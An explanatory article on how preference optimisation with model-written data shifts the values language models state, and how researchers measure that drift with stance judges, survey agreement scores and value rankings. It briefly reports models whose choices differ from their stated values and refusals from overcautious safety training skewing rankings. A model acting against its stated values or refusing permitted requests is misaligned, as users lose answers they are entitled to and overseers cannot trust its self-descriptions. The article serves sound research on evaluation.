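# Training language models on synthetic preference data: how it changes the values they state and whether the changes last

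## What synthetic preference data is and how models are trained on it

Synthetic preference data is training data for language models in which a model wrote the responses, chose the better one, or both. It usually consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers train on these pairs late in a model's development, mostly to make the model more helpful or less harmful, but this training can also change the opinions and priorities the model expresses.

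Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked language models "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" One response might be a paragraph on the jobs that immigrants fill, and another might be a paragraph on strained housing and a country's right to decide who enters. If the first is labeled as chosen and the second as rejected, training makes the first more probable relative to the second. Reversing the labels has the opposite effect. Bhatia and colleagues had an open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained other models on these pairs, once with the supporting responses chosen and once with the labels reversed.

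Such a pair doesn't specify which difference the model should learn. The two paragraphs differ in their stance on immigration, but also in wording and perhaps in length or warmth, and training uses every difference between them. Nobody could tell from a single pair which difference the model will pick up. Over thousands of pairs, the effects of recurring differences accumulate, whether or not anyone intended them.

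### The stages of training

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue an essay for closed borders or one against them, depending on how the essay begins. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then trains on example prompts and responses until it answers questions in the manner of the examples. Preference optimisation follows, in which the model trains on the preference pairs.

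Many pipelines end with reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the model towards those that scored well. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, or from a reward model, a separate network trained on preference pairs to predict which response a judge would prefer. When a reward model is used, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning are the same stage, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) if the judges are people. More recent pipelines tend to separate the two. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines two openly documented model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which both go through SFT, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement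 learning on automatically checkable tasks.

### The four objectives

Each stage after pretraining comes down to a quantity that training makes as small or as large as possible. For SFT it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example response to it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which makes the example responses more probable. There is no rejected response, so a model fine-tuned on the pro-immigration paragraph is shown what to reproduce but gets no explicit signal about what to avoid.

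The older way of using pairs has two steps, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before replacing them. The first step fits a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

$y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives to response $y$. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning, an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model: equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The second step trains the language model to earn high scores:

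$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

The responses $y$ now come from the model being trained instead of a file. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two are the same. $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. People usually maximise the expression with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, and commonly call the whole procedure PPO. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate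 only on text like the text it was fitted to, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model by way of some algebra. For any reward $r$, the distribution $\pi_r$ that maximises the expression above stands in a known ratio to the reference model:

$$\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

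In words, the best model is the reference model with each response made more or less probable according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one, and in practice nobody can compute it, because it sums over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but the two language models:

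$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is the probability of a response under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model, and the other symbols are defined as before. $\rho_\theta(x,y_w)$ and $\rho_\theta(x,y_l)$ measure how much the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses have changed since training began. Each update raises the first relative to the second, and the effect is stronger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. Someone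 who wants a model to produce a particular statement should therefore check that statement's probability directly.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference model as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a_\theta(x,y_w) - a_\theta(x,y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad a_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}.$$

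$|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, so $a_\theta(x,y)$ is the response's average log-probability per token. $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the chosen response should lead, and a pair affects the model less as its lead grows past that margin. $\beta$ here only scales the scores. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO optimises this average directly because it is close to what determines the text a model generates. When they removed the division by length, the model produced long, repetitive text.

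Models trained with DPO and SimPO learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, which can matter more than the quality of the chosen ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 3 models, reports that further SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the model's results on every evaluation. Preference optimisation that paired those same responses with rejected ones from a weaker model raised the results well above the starting point. The evaluations measured ability, not values, but the mechanism is general. Reading only the chosen responses is a poor way to predict what a model will learn from a dataset, because part of what it learns depends on what the rejected responses lack.

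### What β means

From here on, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to it. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either immigration paragraph, and the reward favours the first by 1 point. Under the closed-form solution above, the optimal model gives the first paragraph about 52% of the time with $\beta = 10$, about 73% with $\beta = 1$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$.

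Descriptions of $\beta$ differ between papers, and sometimes within one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, weight the penalty by $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means more optimisation pressure. This is only a difference in notation, and their 10 is equivalent to 0.1 here. Blank and colleagues give the standard DPO reward but loosely describe $\beta$ as the strength of the preference update. Bhatia and colleagues write that a large $\beta$ keeps PPO near the reference model, but a few paragraphs later they write that a small $\beta$ does so for DPO, and they take an experiment to confirm this. Their DPO formula is standard, so notation cannot explain the reversal. One possible explanation is that $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient in DPO, so a larger $\beta$ makes the first updates larger. A short run might then move further from the reference model,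 even though training to convergence would end closer to it.

Meng and colleagues measured the divergence on held-out chosen responses and found that it fell as $\beta$ rose. It fell for both DPO and SimPO, though less steeply for SimPO, which trains without a reference model. In SimPO, this is probably because a larger $\beta$ lets a smaller gap in probability satisfy the same margin. Values of $\beta$ do not carry over between the two methods. For SimPO, Meng and colleagues found that $\beta$ worked well between 2.0 and 2.5, with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Comparisons between runs are more reliable when they use the formula and the measured divergence rather than a verbal description of $\beta$.

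### From human labels to model-written data

At first, people supplied the preference judgments. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to help train its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The contractors wrote example responses for SFT and ranked the model's outputs for the reward model. SFT, reward model training and PPO used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts respectively. Ouyang and colleagues said the result mostly reflected the preferences of the labellers and the researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense.

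Later in 2022 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used a model for part of this work. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which starts from a short list of written principles called the constitution. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content. The researchers then instructed it to criticise its answer against a principle and rewrite the answer accordingly. They did this four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites.

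In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt. A feedback model then compared them, as options A and B, using a principle such as choosing the response a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The probabilities it assigned to A and B became the label. The 182,831 comparisons labelled this way covered only harmlessness, and the researchers mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a reward model on the combined data, then used it to train the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning.

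Cost was one motive for using AI feedback, and legibility was another. Bai and colleagues argued that anyone can read a list of principles, while nobody can summarise what tens of thousands of separate labels add up to. They also acknowledged that automating supervision might obscure how decisions are made. Both points seem right. The principles are public and short, but readers can't tell from them how a feedback model will apply "ethical" in a given comparison.

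Open datasets soon took the same approach. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored all 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They argued that human annotation is limited by money, time and the annotators' knowledge, while model annotation scales cheaply and improves with the model. They also noted that preference data at sufficient scale "reflects the intrinsic values of the annotators". If that is true of people, it is presumably true of GPT-4. None of the four criteria concerns a moral or political position, so if the scores lean one way on a question like immigration, the criteria did not call for it.

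Some pipelines now build much of their preference data without a judge. Blank and colleagues report that OLMo 3's DPO stage includes 125,000 pairs in which the chosen response comes from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected response comes from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. These labels are based only on the assumption that the larger model writes better. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from the output of 23 open models.

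Anthropic has extended its own method, publishing a new, much longer constitution on 21 January 2026. Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), described it as formalising how the company trains Claude to reason about values in unfamiliar situations. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to write conversations in which it might be relevant, write responses that follow it, and rank possible responses. All of this material can be used to train later models. The company also trains on model-written documents and stories.

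A model can supply the prompts, the responses, the judgments or any combination of these. Datasets called synthetic differ a good deal in which of them came from a model.

| Preference data | Prompts | Responses | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | OpenAI's users and the labellers | OpenAI's own models | Human labellers |
| Harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues | 42,496 from people, 140,335 from a model | The fine-tuned model | A feedback model applying written principles |
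| UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues | Six existing datasets | 17 models | GPT-4 |
| Immigration and other topics, Bhatia and colleagues | Two existing preference datasets | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | The researchers, by the stance they had requested |

Even InstructGPT's comparisons were partly synthetic by this standard, since models wrote the responses that people ranked. Values can enter through the prompts, the responses or the judgments. The prompts determine which topics come up, the responses determine which positions the judge can choose between, and the judgments determine which of those positions the model is trained towards. If both responses in a pair favour immigration, for example, no human or machine judge can use that pair to teach opposition to it. Replacing only the judge may therefore fail to correct an unwanted lean in a trained model, because the lean may come from the prompts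 or the responses.

### Stated values and what a model does

A stated value is a position or priority that a model expresses in its answers. Bhatia and colleagues give this an exact form. For a topic $T$, such as immigration, they define

$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}_T,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,p(s\mid x,y,T)\,\big]_{s\in\mathcal{S}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}_T$ is a set of questions on the topic that call for a judgment, not just a fact, $y$ is the model's response to one of them, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains three stances: support, neutral and oppose. $p(s\mid x,y,T)$ is the probability that the response takes stance $s$. $v_\theta(T)$ is a set of three averages, say 0.7 support, 0.2 neutral and 0.1 oppose. A researcher can compute it before and after training and subtract to measure how the model's stated value changed.

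Bhatia and colleagues treat stances as signs of an underlying value and liken their approach to revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer what people want from choices where taking one thing means giving up another. The comparison overstates the similarity. A model gives up nothing when it answers a question about immigration, so its answer is closer to a reply in an opinion survey.

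The training objectives only adjust the probability of certain texts after certain prompts. An AI agent that sorts visa applications also acts by producing text, such as a command or an entry in a form, so statements and actions aren't sharply distinct. But the agent's prompts look nothing like "Should we close the gates?", and no pair in the training data covered them. Whether a change in a model's statements carries over to its actions depends on how the training generalises. In experiments that test both, some models have made choices that differ from their statements.

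Anthropic's alignment researchers report that training Claude on documents about its constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its results on alignment tests that looked nothing like the training material. They also report that demonstrations of the desired behaviour were often not enough by themselves. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals. They also leave open whether a model's reports about itself reflect what happens inside it, so asking a model whether it really holds a value only produces another stated value.

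## Measuring the values a model states

A model's stated values are measured before any training and again at every saved checkpoint, with the same questions, sampling settings, judge model and judge instructions. Keeping the responses as well as the scores is useful because companies update and retire judge models, and a new judge can rescore the stored responses.

Researchers have measured the positions a model takes in open answers, how closely it agrees with groups of survey respondents, the values it expresses in free text, and the choices it makes when two values conflict. A change in how often the model refuses to answer can distort any of these measurements.

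### Stance distributions

Measuring the stance distribution $v_\theta(T)$, defined above, requires a set of questions. Bhatia and colleagues built theirs, V-PRISM, from 8,100 value-related prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset, PRISM. GPT-4o rephrased the prompts as plain questions, and a clustering algorithm grouped them by meaning into 22 topics. The researchers kept 11 topics on which people clearly disagree: abortion, climate action, elections, economic and social policy, work and labour rights, religion, family, the death penalty, immigration, racism, and gender and LGBTQ+ rights. GPT-4o then filtered out questions that didn't have several sides, and the researchers randomly selected 50 of the remaining questions per topic, for a total of 550.

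At each checkpoint the model answers every question five times, in at most 256 tokens, which gives 2,750 responses. GPT-4o then receives the question, the response and the name of the topic, and classifies the response as support, neutral or oppose. The researchers record the probability it gives to each option, and average these probabilities over the five responses to each question and then over the topic's 50 questions.

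The judge rates the stance towards the topic, not the answer to the question, so "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as opposing immigration. The judge receives only the topic's name, which is clear enough for immigration or the death penalty but ambiguous for "family and relationship values". When writing training data, the researchers defined support on this topic as favouring non-traditional relationships, but the judge might well count praise of the traditional family as support. Anyone reusing the set can avoid this ambiguity by defining support and opposition for each topic.

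Bhatia and colleagues summarise a change with two numbers. The drift magnitude is the change in the share of stance $s$ between checkpoints $t$ and $t'$, usually the start and end of a training stage:

$$M_{s}(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_{t}(T)_s.$$

The drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the share comes close to its most extreme value:

$$\eta_{s}(t,t') = \frac{\eta^{\text{ext}}}{\eta^{\text{total}}}.$$

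Here $\eta^{\text{total}}$ is the number of training steps in the stage, and $\eta^{\text{ext}}$ is the number of steps until the share enters the 95% confidence interval around its eventual peak or low point. Suppose the neutral share on immigration rises from 0.40 to 0.78 and reaches the interval around its peak after 180 of 2,000 steps. The drift magnitude is 0.38 and the drift time is 0.09. The three shares add up to one, so the support and opposition shares together fell by 0.38.

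Drift magnitude depends only on where a share starts and ends, while drift time depends on when it reaches its extreme. A share that rises early and falls back to where it began has a magnitude of zero and a short drift time, so it's worth plotting the whole curve. Drift time also means little when the share has barely moved, because its peak is then just noise. In one run by Bhatia and colleagues, support for immigration had a magnitude of 0.00 but a drift time of 0.34. Checkpoint spacing also limits how short a drift time can be measured. Their longer fine-tuning runs took about 6,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500, so the shortest measurable drift time was about 0.08. Checkpoints should be closest together at the start of training, when values can move quickly.

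The same judge can score training data. The value gap of a preference pair is the distance between the stance distributions of its two responses:

$$g(x,y_w,y_l) = \big\lVert\, p(\cdot\mid x,y_w,T) - p(\cdot\mid x,y_l,T) \,\big\rVert_2 .$$

The gap between a chosen and a rejected response is the straight-line distance between their scores for support, neutral and oppose, and it ranges from 0 to about 1.41. A chosen response scored (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) and a rejected one scored (0.0, 0.1, 0.9) have a gap of 1.27. Two mostly neutral responses, scored (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), have a gap of 0.14. Measuring the gap before training takes little effort and shows whether the pairs contrast on the value at all.

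### Agreement with survey groups

A stance distribution describes a model's position but doesn't show which groups of people share it. To find out, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, use OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked a panel of Americans. They compare Democrats with Republicans, more educated people with less educated people, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they keep only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale, which leaves 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. The model's answer is the option number it gives the highest probability.

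Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of questions on which the model's answer matches the most common answer of group 1 and of group 2. The agreement score is

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2},$$

so 0.5 means equal agreement with both. The amplification score compares this with the training data. If a proportion $p$ of the training examples carried group 1's answer and the rest carried group 2's, then

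$$\text{Amp} = \begin{cases} \text{Agr} - p, & p > 0.5,\\ p - \text{Agr}, & p < 0.5.\end{cases}$$

A positive amplification score means that the model's answers match group 1 more often than its training data did. If 130 answers match group 1 and 50 match group 2, agreement is 130/180, or 0.72. If group 1's share of the training data was 0.60, amplification is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12.

The calculation excludes answers that match neither group. If those 180 answers came from 200 questions, counting the other 20 would lower agreement to 0.65 and amplification to 0.05. Liu and colleagues found that answers matching neither group were rare on questions whose content the training had covered, but made up roughly 8% to 19% of answers on other questions. Agreement cannot exceed 1, so the maximum amplification depends on the mix. It is 0.10 for a mix of 0.90 and 0.40 for a mix of 0.60. Across the eight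 unbalanced mixes that Liu and colleagues tested, from 0.1 to 0.9, the maximum averages 0.25, so an average amplification of 0.17, for example, would be about two-thirds of the highest possible score.

There is a more serious difficulty with counting only the top answer. Imagine a model that learned a 60:40 mix perfectly and gives group 1's answer a probability of 0.6 on every question. Group 1's answer comes out on top every time, so agreement is 1.0 and amplification is 0.40, although the model's probabilities match its data exactly. Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis with full answer distributions:

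$$\text{Agr}_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d(M,g_2) - d(M,g_1)}{2\,d(g_1,g_2)}.$$

$M$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ stand for the answer distributions of the model and the two groups. The distance $d$, averaged over questions, measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. Amplification shrank on this score for every training method tested, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. A study that reports only top answers probably overstates amplification.

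They also report the model's confidence, $C = 1 - H/\log k$, where $H$ is the entropy (the spread) of its probabilities over $k$ options. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a confidence of 0.03, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.53, though the top answer is the same. For tests of pressure, they use a flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the model switches to the other group's answer, out of those on which it first gave the answer of the group it leans towards.

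This method has no usable baseline before SFT. The three base models that Liu and colleagues tested picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. Base models haven't learned to answer by number, so their choices don't measure their values. Open-ended answers work better at this stage. Bhatia and colleagues got them from base models by adding "Response:" after the question.

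### Values in free text

Positions on public controversies are only part of what a model expresses. A response about a lost job can show empathy or bluntness without taking a side on anything. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, measure this by having a model, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, read each response and list the values it expresses, in its own words. The score for a value $k$ is the share of $N$ responses whose list contains it:

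$$f_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[k \in V(x_i,y_i)\big].$$

Here $V(x_i,y_i)$ is the list of values for response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$, and the bracket equals 1 when value $k$ is on that list and 0 otherwise. The prompts are 6,360 writing requests from the IssueBench collection. They cover 212 political issues, each with a positive, a negative and a neutral framing, and use ten templates, such as an essay or a bad rap.

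Three human annotators checked 100 labelled responses for each of 15 values. They saw the target value among three distractors and could mark any or none. Precision, the share of the model's labels that at least one annotator confirmed, averaged 77%. It was 99% for violence, 84% for honesty, 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy. The result for empathy is poor even by this lenient standard. On 46% of the examples, no value was marked by all three annotators.

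Arora and colleagues suggest that empathy scores badly because people expect it of every chatbot and only mark it when a response is unusually empathetic. If so, the labelling model has a lower threshold for empathy than people do, which isn't exactly an error. Either way, when the model counts more empathy, readers may not notice any difference in the responses. The 77% figure also weights each value equally, although empathy is by far the most common label in the paper's data. Weighting by the number of examples lowers the figure to about 64%.

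The annotators checked only responses that already had the label, so precision doesn't show how often the labeling model missed honesty or empathy. Those responses came from existing preference datasets, while the final scores come from political essays and raps. A developer who cares about one value should repeat the check for that value on their own model's output, and include responses without the label.

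### Forced trade-offs and refusals

Most models will express both honesty and kindness when the two don't conflict. A harder test uses requests in which favouring one value means giving less weight to the other. One large set has 43,960 queries, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values, and researchers have run it on OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model after each stage of training. Every query comes with 14 reference responses written by Claude 4 Opus, seven for each value, on a scale from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). A judge model uses these references to score the tested model's response on both scales. The value with the higher score counts as the one the model favoured for that query.

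The Bradley-Terry model, used above for rewards, turns these wins into a ranking. It fits a score $b_i$ to each value, so that value $i$ beats value $j$ with probability $\sigma(b_i - b_j)$. Researchers compare the rankings at two checkpoints with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is unchanged. These probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the method can show that a model now puts privacy ahead of creativity, but not that it expresses both more strongly than before. The frequency count complements this method because it can detect such an increase, though it can't show which value the model puts first.

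Refusals complicate this test. For example, a request to reproduce a chapter of a recent novel sets intellectual property against access to knowledge, and the response that most favours intellectual property is a refusal. A model that refuses because safety training has made it overcautious in general therefore scores a win for intellectual property, and it scores further wins for every other value whose strongest expression is a refusal. One can give each value a refusal score, the share of its top-rated reference responses that are refusals. Across 12 leading models, many value rankings correlated strongly with this score, positively for the Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A model's profile across 265 values may therefore largely reflect whether it tends to refuse.

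A second version of the test helped only partly. It used queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse, and reference responses without refusals. Safety-related values still tended to rise and fall together, either because they share a common cause or because the test fails to separate them. It seems prudent to report a joint shift as one change towards or away from caution, unless the values also move independently.

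Stance distributions have a similar problem. The judge's instructions in V-PRISM count avoiding a stance as neutral. Bhatia and colleagues sorted 500 neutral examples from a fine-tuning dataset and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The rise in neutrality from 0.40 to 0.78 in the example above could therefore mean that the model learned to lay out both sides of immigration, or that it learned to say it can't discuss the topic. These outcomes are very different for a user, so the judge should have separate options for refusals and balanced discussions. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of bias in international conflicts, the judge marks each response as a full refusal, a partial refusal or no refusal, and rates its bias separately.

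Leaving out refusals creates a different error. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of political stance, defines a model's lean as its average position on a five-point scale, excluding refusals, minus 3. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, half at position 2 and half at position 4, for a lean of 0. After training, it refuses 30 of the prompts it used to answer at 2. Its lean is now +0.43, though none of the remaining answers changed. Comparing only the prompts that the model answered both before and after training removes this false shift, and the refusal rate should be reported with the result.

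### Question format and wording

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but the option a model picks may not match what it writes in an open-ended answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) recounts earlier findings that a model's most probable first token often differs from its open-ended answer to the same survey question, and that telling the model to take a clear stance changes which option it picks. Chatbot users rarely offer numbered options, so when the two formats conflict, the open-ended answer is better evidence of what users will read.

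The order of the options also affects the values a model appears to hold. Liu and colleagues retested their trained models with altered questions. Asking for the model's "own view", or adding that there is no right answer, changed the results fairly little. Reversing the order of the options while keeping the numbers in place usually reversed the result, so that models trained on more Democratic answers now appeared more Republican. On a scale from "very harmful" to "very helpful", a model can learn to favour high or low numbers without learning much about the content. This weakens the case that their agreement score measures opinions, at least for models trained on numbered answers in a fixed order. Instruction-tuned models without the opinion training were also sensitive to order. When the options were reversed, they chose different content than in the other versions of the questions about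 half the time. Randomising the order in both training and testing is a simple precaution.

Questionnaires borrowed from psychology do not necessarily measure a model's values well. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found low reliability when the order of the answer options changed. The scores correlated only weakly, or even negatively, with the models' behaviour on related tasks. Another weakness, according to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), is that it is often obvious what an item tests. Using more questionnaires may not help much, because agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered 45 questionnaires, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences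 between models.

When survey questions are the only option, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) recommends letting the model reason before it answers, drawing dozens of samples per question and reporting several metrics. Two common metrics, mean-squared distance and KL divergence, were only weakly correlated on the World Values Survey. The paper adds a check on whether a model's answers to different questions are related in the same way as people's answers, since a model can match the average human answer to every question and still give a combination of answers that no actual respondent would.

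The wording of open questions can also bias the answers. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" suggests a yes, so a model that has become more agreeable will seem to have changed its position on immigration. Asking each question in both directions distinguishes agreeableness from a change in position.

### How far to trust a model judge

All the open-ended measures rely on a model to interpret text. In a check on V-PRISM, two of the researchers reviewed 100 responses alongside GPT-4o's ratings and agreed with 92% of the ratings. Given the sample size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 96%. Seeing the ratings also probably made the researchers more likely to agree with them than if they had labelled the responses from scratch.

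Other checks found lower agreement. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three volunteers rated the left-right lean of 100 responses from the condition on which the model judges had agreed least. The judges' average score correlated with the volunteers' ratings at 0.626. That is high enough to detect a trend over hundreds of responses, but too low to rely on the judges' score for any single response.

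Researchers often check judges by comparing them with each other, but this can't reveal a bias that all the judges share. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen for their different political leanings, and they agreed closely. But when they scored a deliberately balanced text, on a scale where zero is balanced and positive numbers mean left-leaning, all three rated it left-leaning, with an average of +15.5 and very little spread.

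| What the judge rated | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stance on 11 topics, Bhatia and colleagues | Two of the researchers, 100 responses | 92% agreement |
| The same stances | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25,000 responses | 93% agreement |
| Political alignment, *PoliticsBench* | Other model judges | κ of 0.84 to 0.91 (agreement corrected for chance) |
| Left-right lean, *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* | Three volunteers, 100 difficult responses | Correlation of 0.626 |
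| Presence of a value, Arora and colleagues | Human annotators, 1,500 responses | 77% precision |

Subtracting the score before training from the score after it cancels a constant error of this kind, which is a good reason to rely on differences. An error that depends on style doesn't cancel if training has changed the style. For example, a judge that scores warmer responses as more supportive will show a value change in any model that has become warmer. The human check should therefore include responses from both the starting model and the trained one, and the annotators shouldn't know which model wrote each response.

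The judge's own politics matter most on contested topics. *Templated or fully synthetic?* took a majority vote among judges from China, the European Union and the United States. They agreed least on the war between Russia and Ukraine, where the Chinese judge, a DeepSeek model, differed most from the others. In *Poli-Bias*, the main judge came from a company whose models were not under test, and a second judge from another family gave consistent rankings. With synthetic preference data, the teacher model should also be kept out of the judging, because it may score a student higher for sounding like the teacher.

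### How many training runs

Training twice on the same data would produce slightly different models, so a score from one run is uncertain even if the judge is perfect. The random seed determines the order of the examples and, in many set-ups, the starting values of the weights that training adds. In an extreme case from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which studies reasoning, not values, puts the variation between runs at about twice the error bar researchers usually report, which covers only the choice of test questions.

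*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that the cost of training keeps most studies from repeating it. That paper uses three seeds, as Liu and colleagues did for part of their work. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the typical standard deviation of the amplification score across seeds was between 0.014 and 0.087, depending on the model and the training method. The amplification of 0.12 in the worked example would be more than eight standard deviations from zero in their steadiest configuration and about 1.4 in their noisiest. Because that score is based on only 180 questions, it also has a sampling error of about 0.07 either way. If it came from a single run, it would take more seeds to tell whether it was a solid finding or mostly luck.

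## Writing the training examples

To change a model's stated value, a developer needs examples in which that value makes a visible difference. There are four common ways to get them. A model can write two opposed responses to the same prompt, or a researcher can select existing pairs that differ on the value. A model can also draft responses and revise them against written principles, or write documents and stories about the intended character. Large projects often combine several methods.

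### Opposed responses to one prompt

The most direct way to get a pair of responses that differ on a value is to prompt a model for each side. Bhatia and colleagues drew the prompts for their opposed pairs from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, another preference dataset. They changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. One version had the model strongly support a named value, and the other had it strongly oppose that value. Both required the model to show its position in every response, "whether factual, creative, or advisory". They chose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct because it rarely refused in early trials, and half of the responses had to argue for unpopular positions.

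This method is best suited to experiments because one model writes both responses under nearly identical instructions, so they should differ less in vocabulary and polish than responses from two different models. A researcher who trains two copies of a model, one with the preference labels swapped, can therefore attribute most of the difference between the copies to the value being tested.

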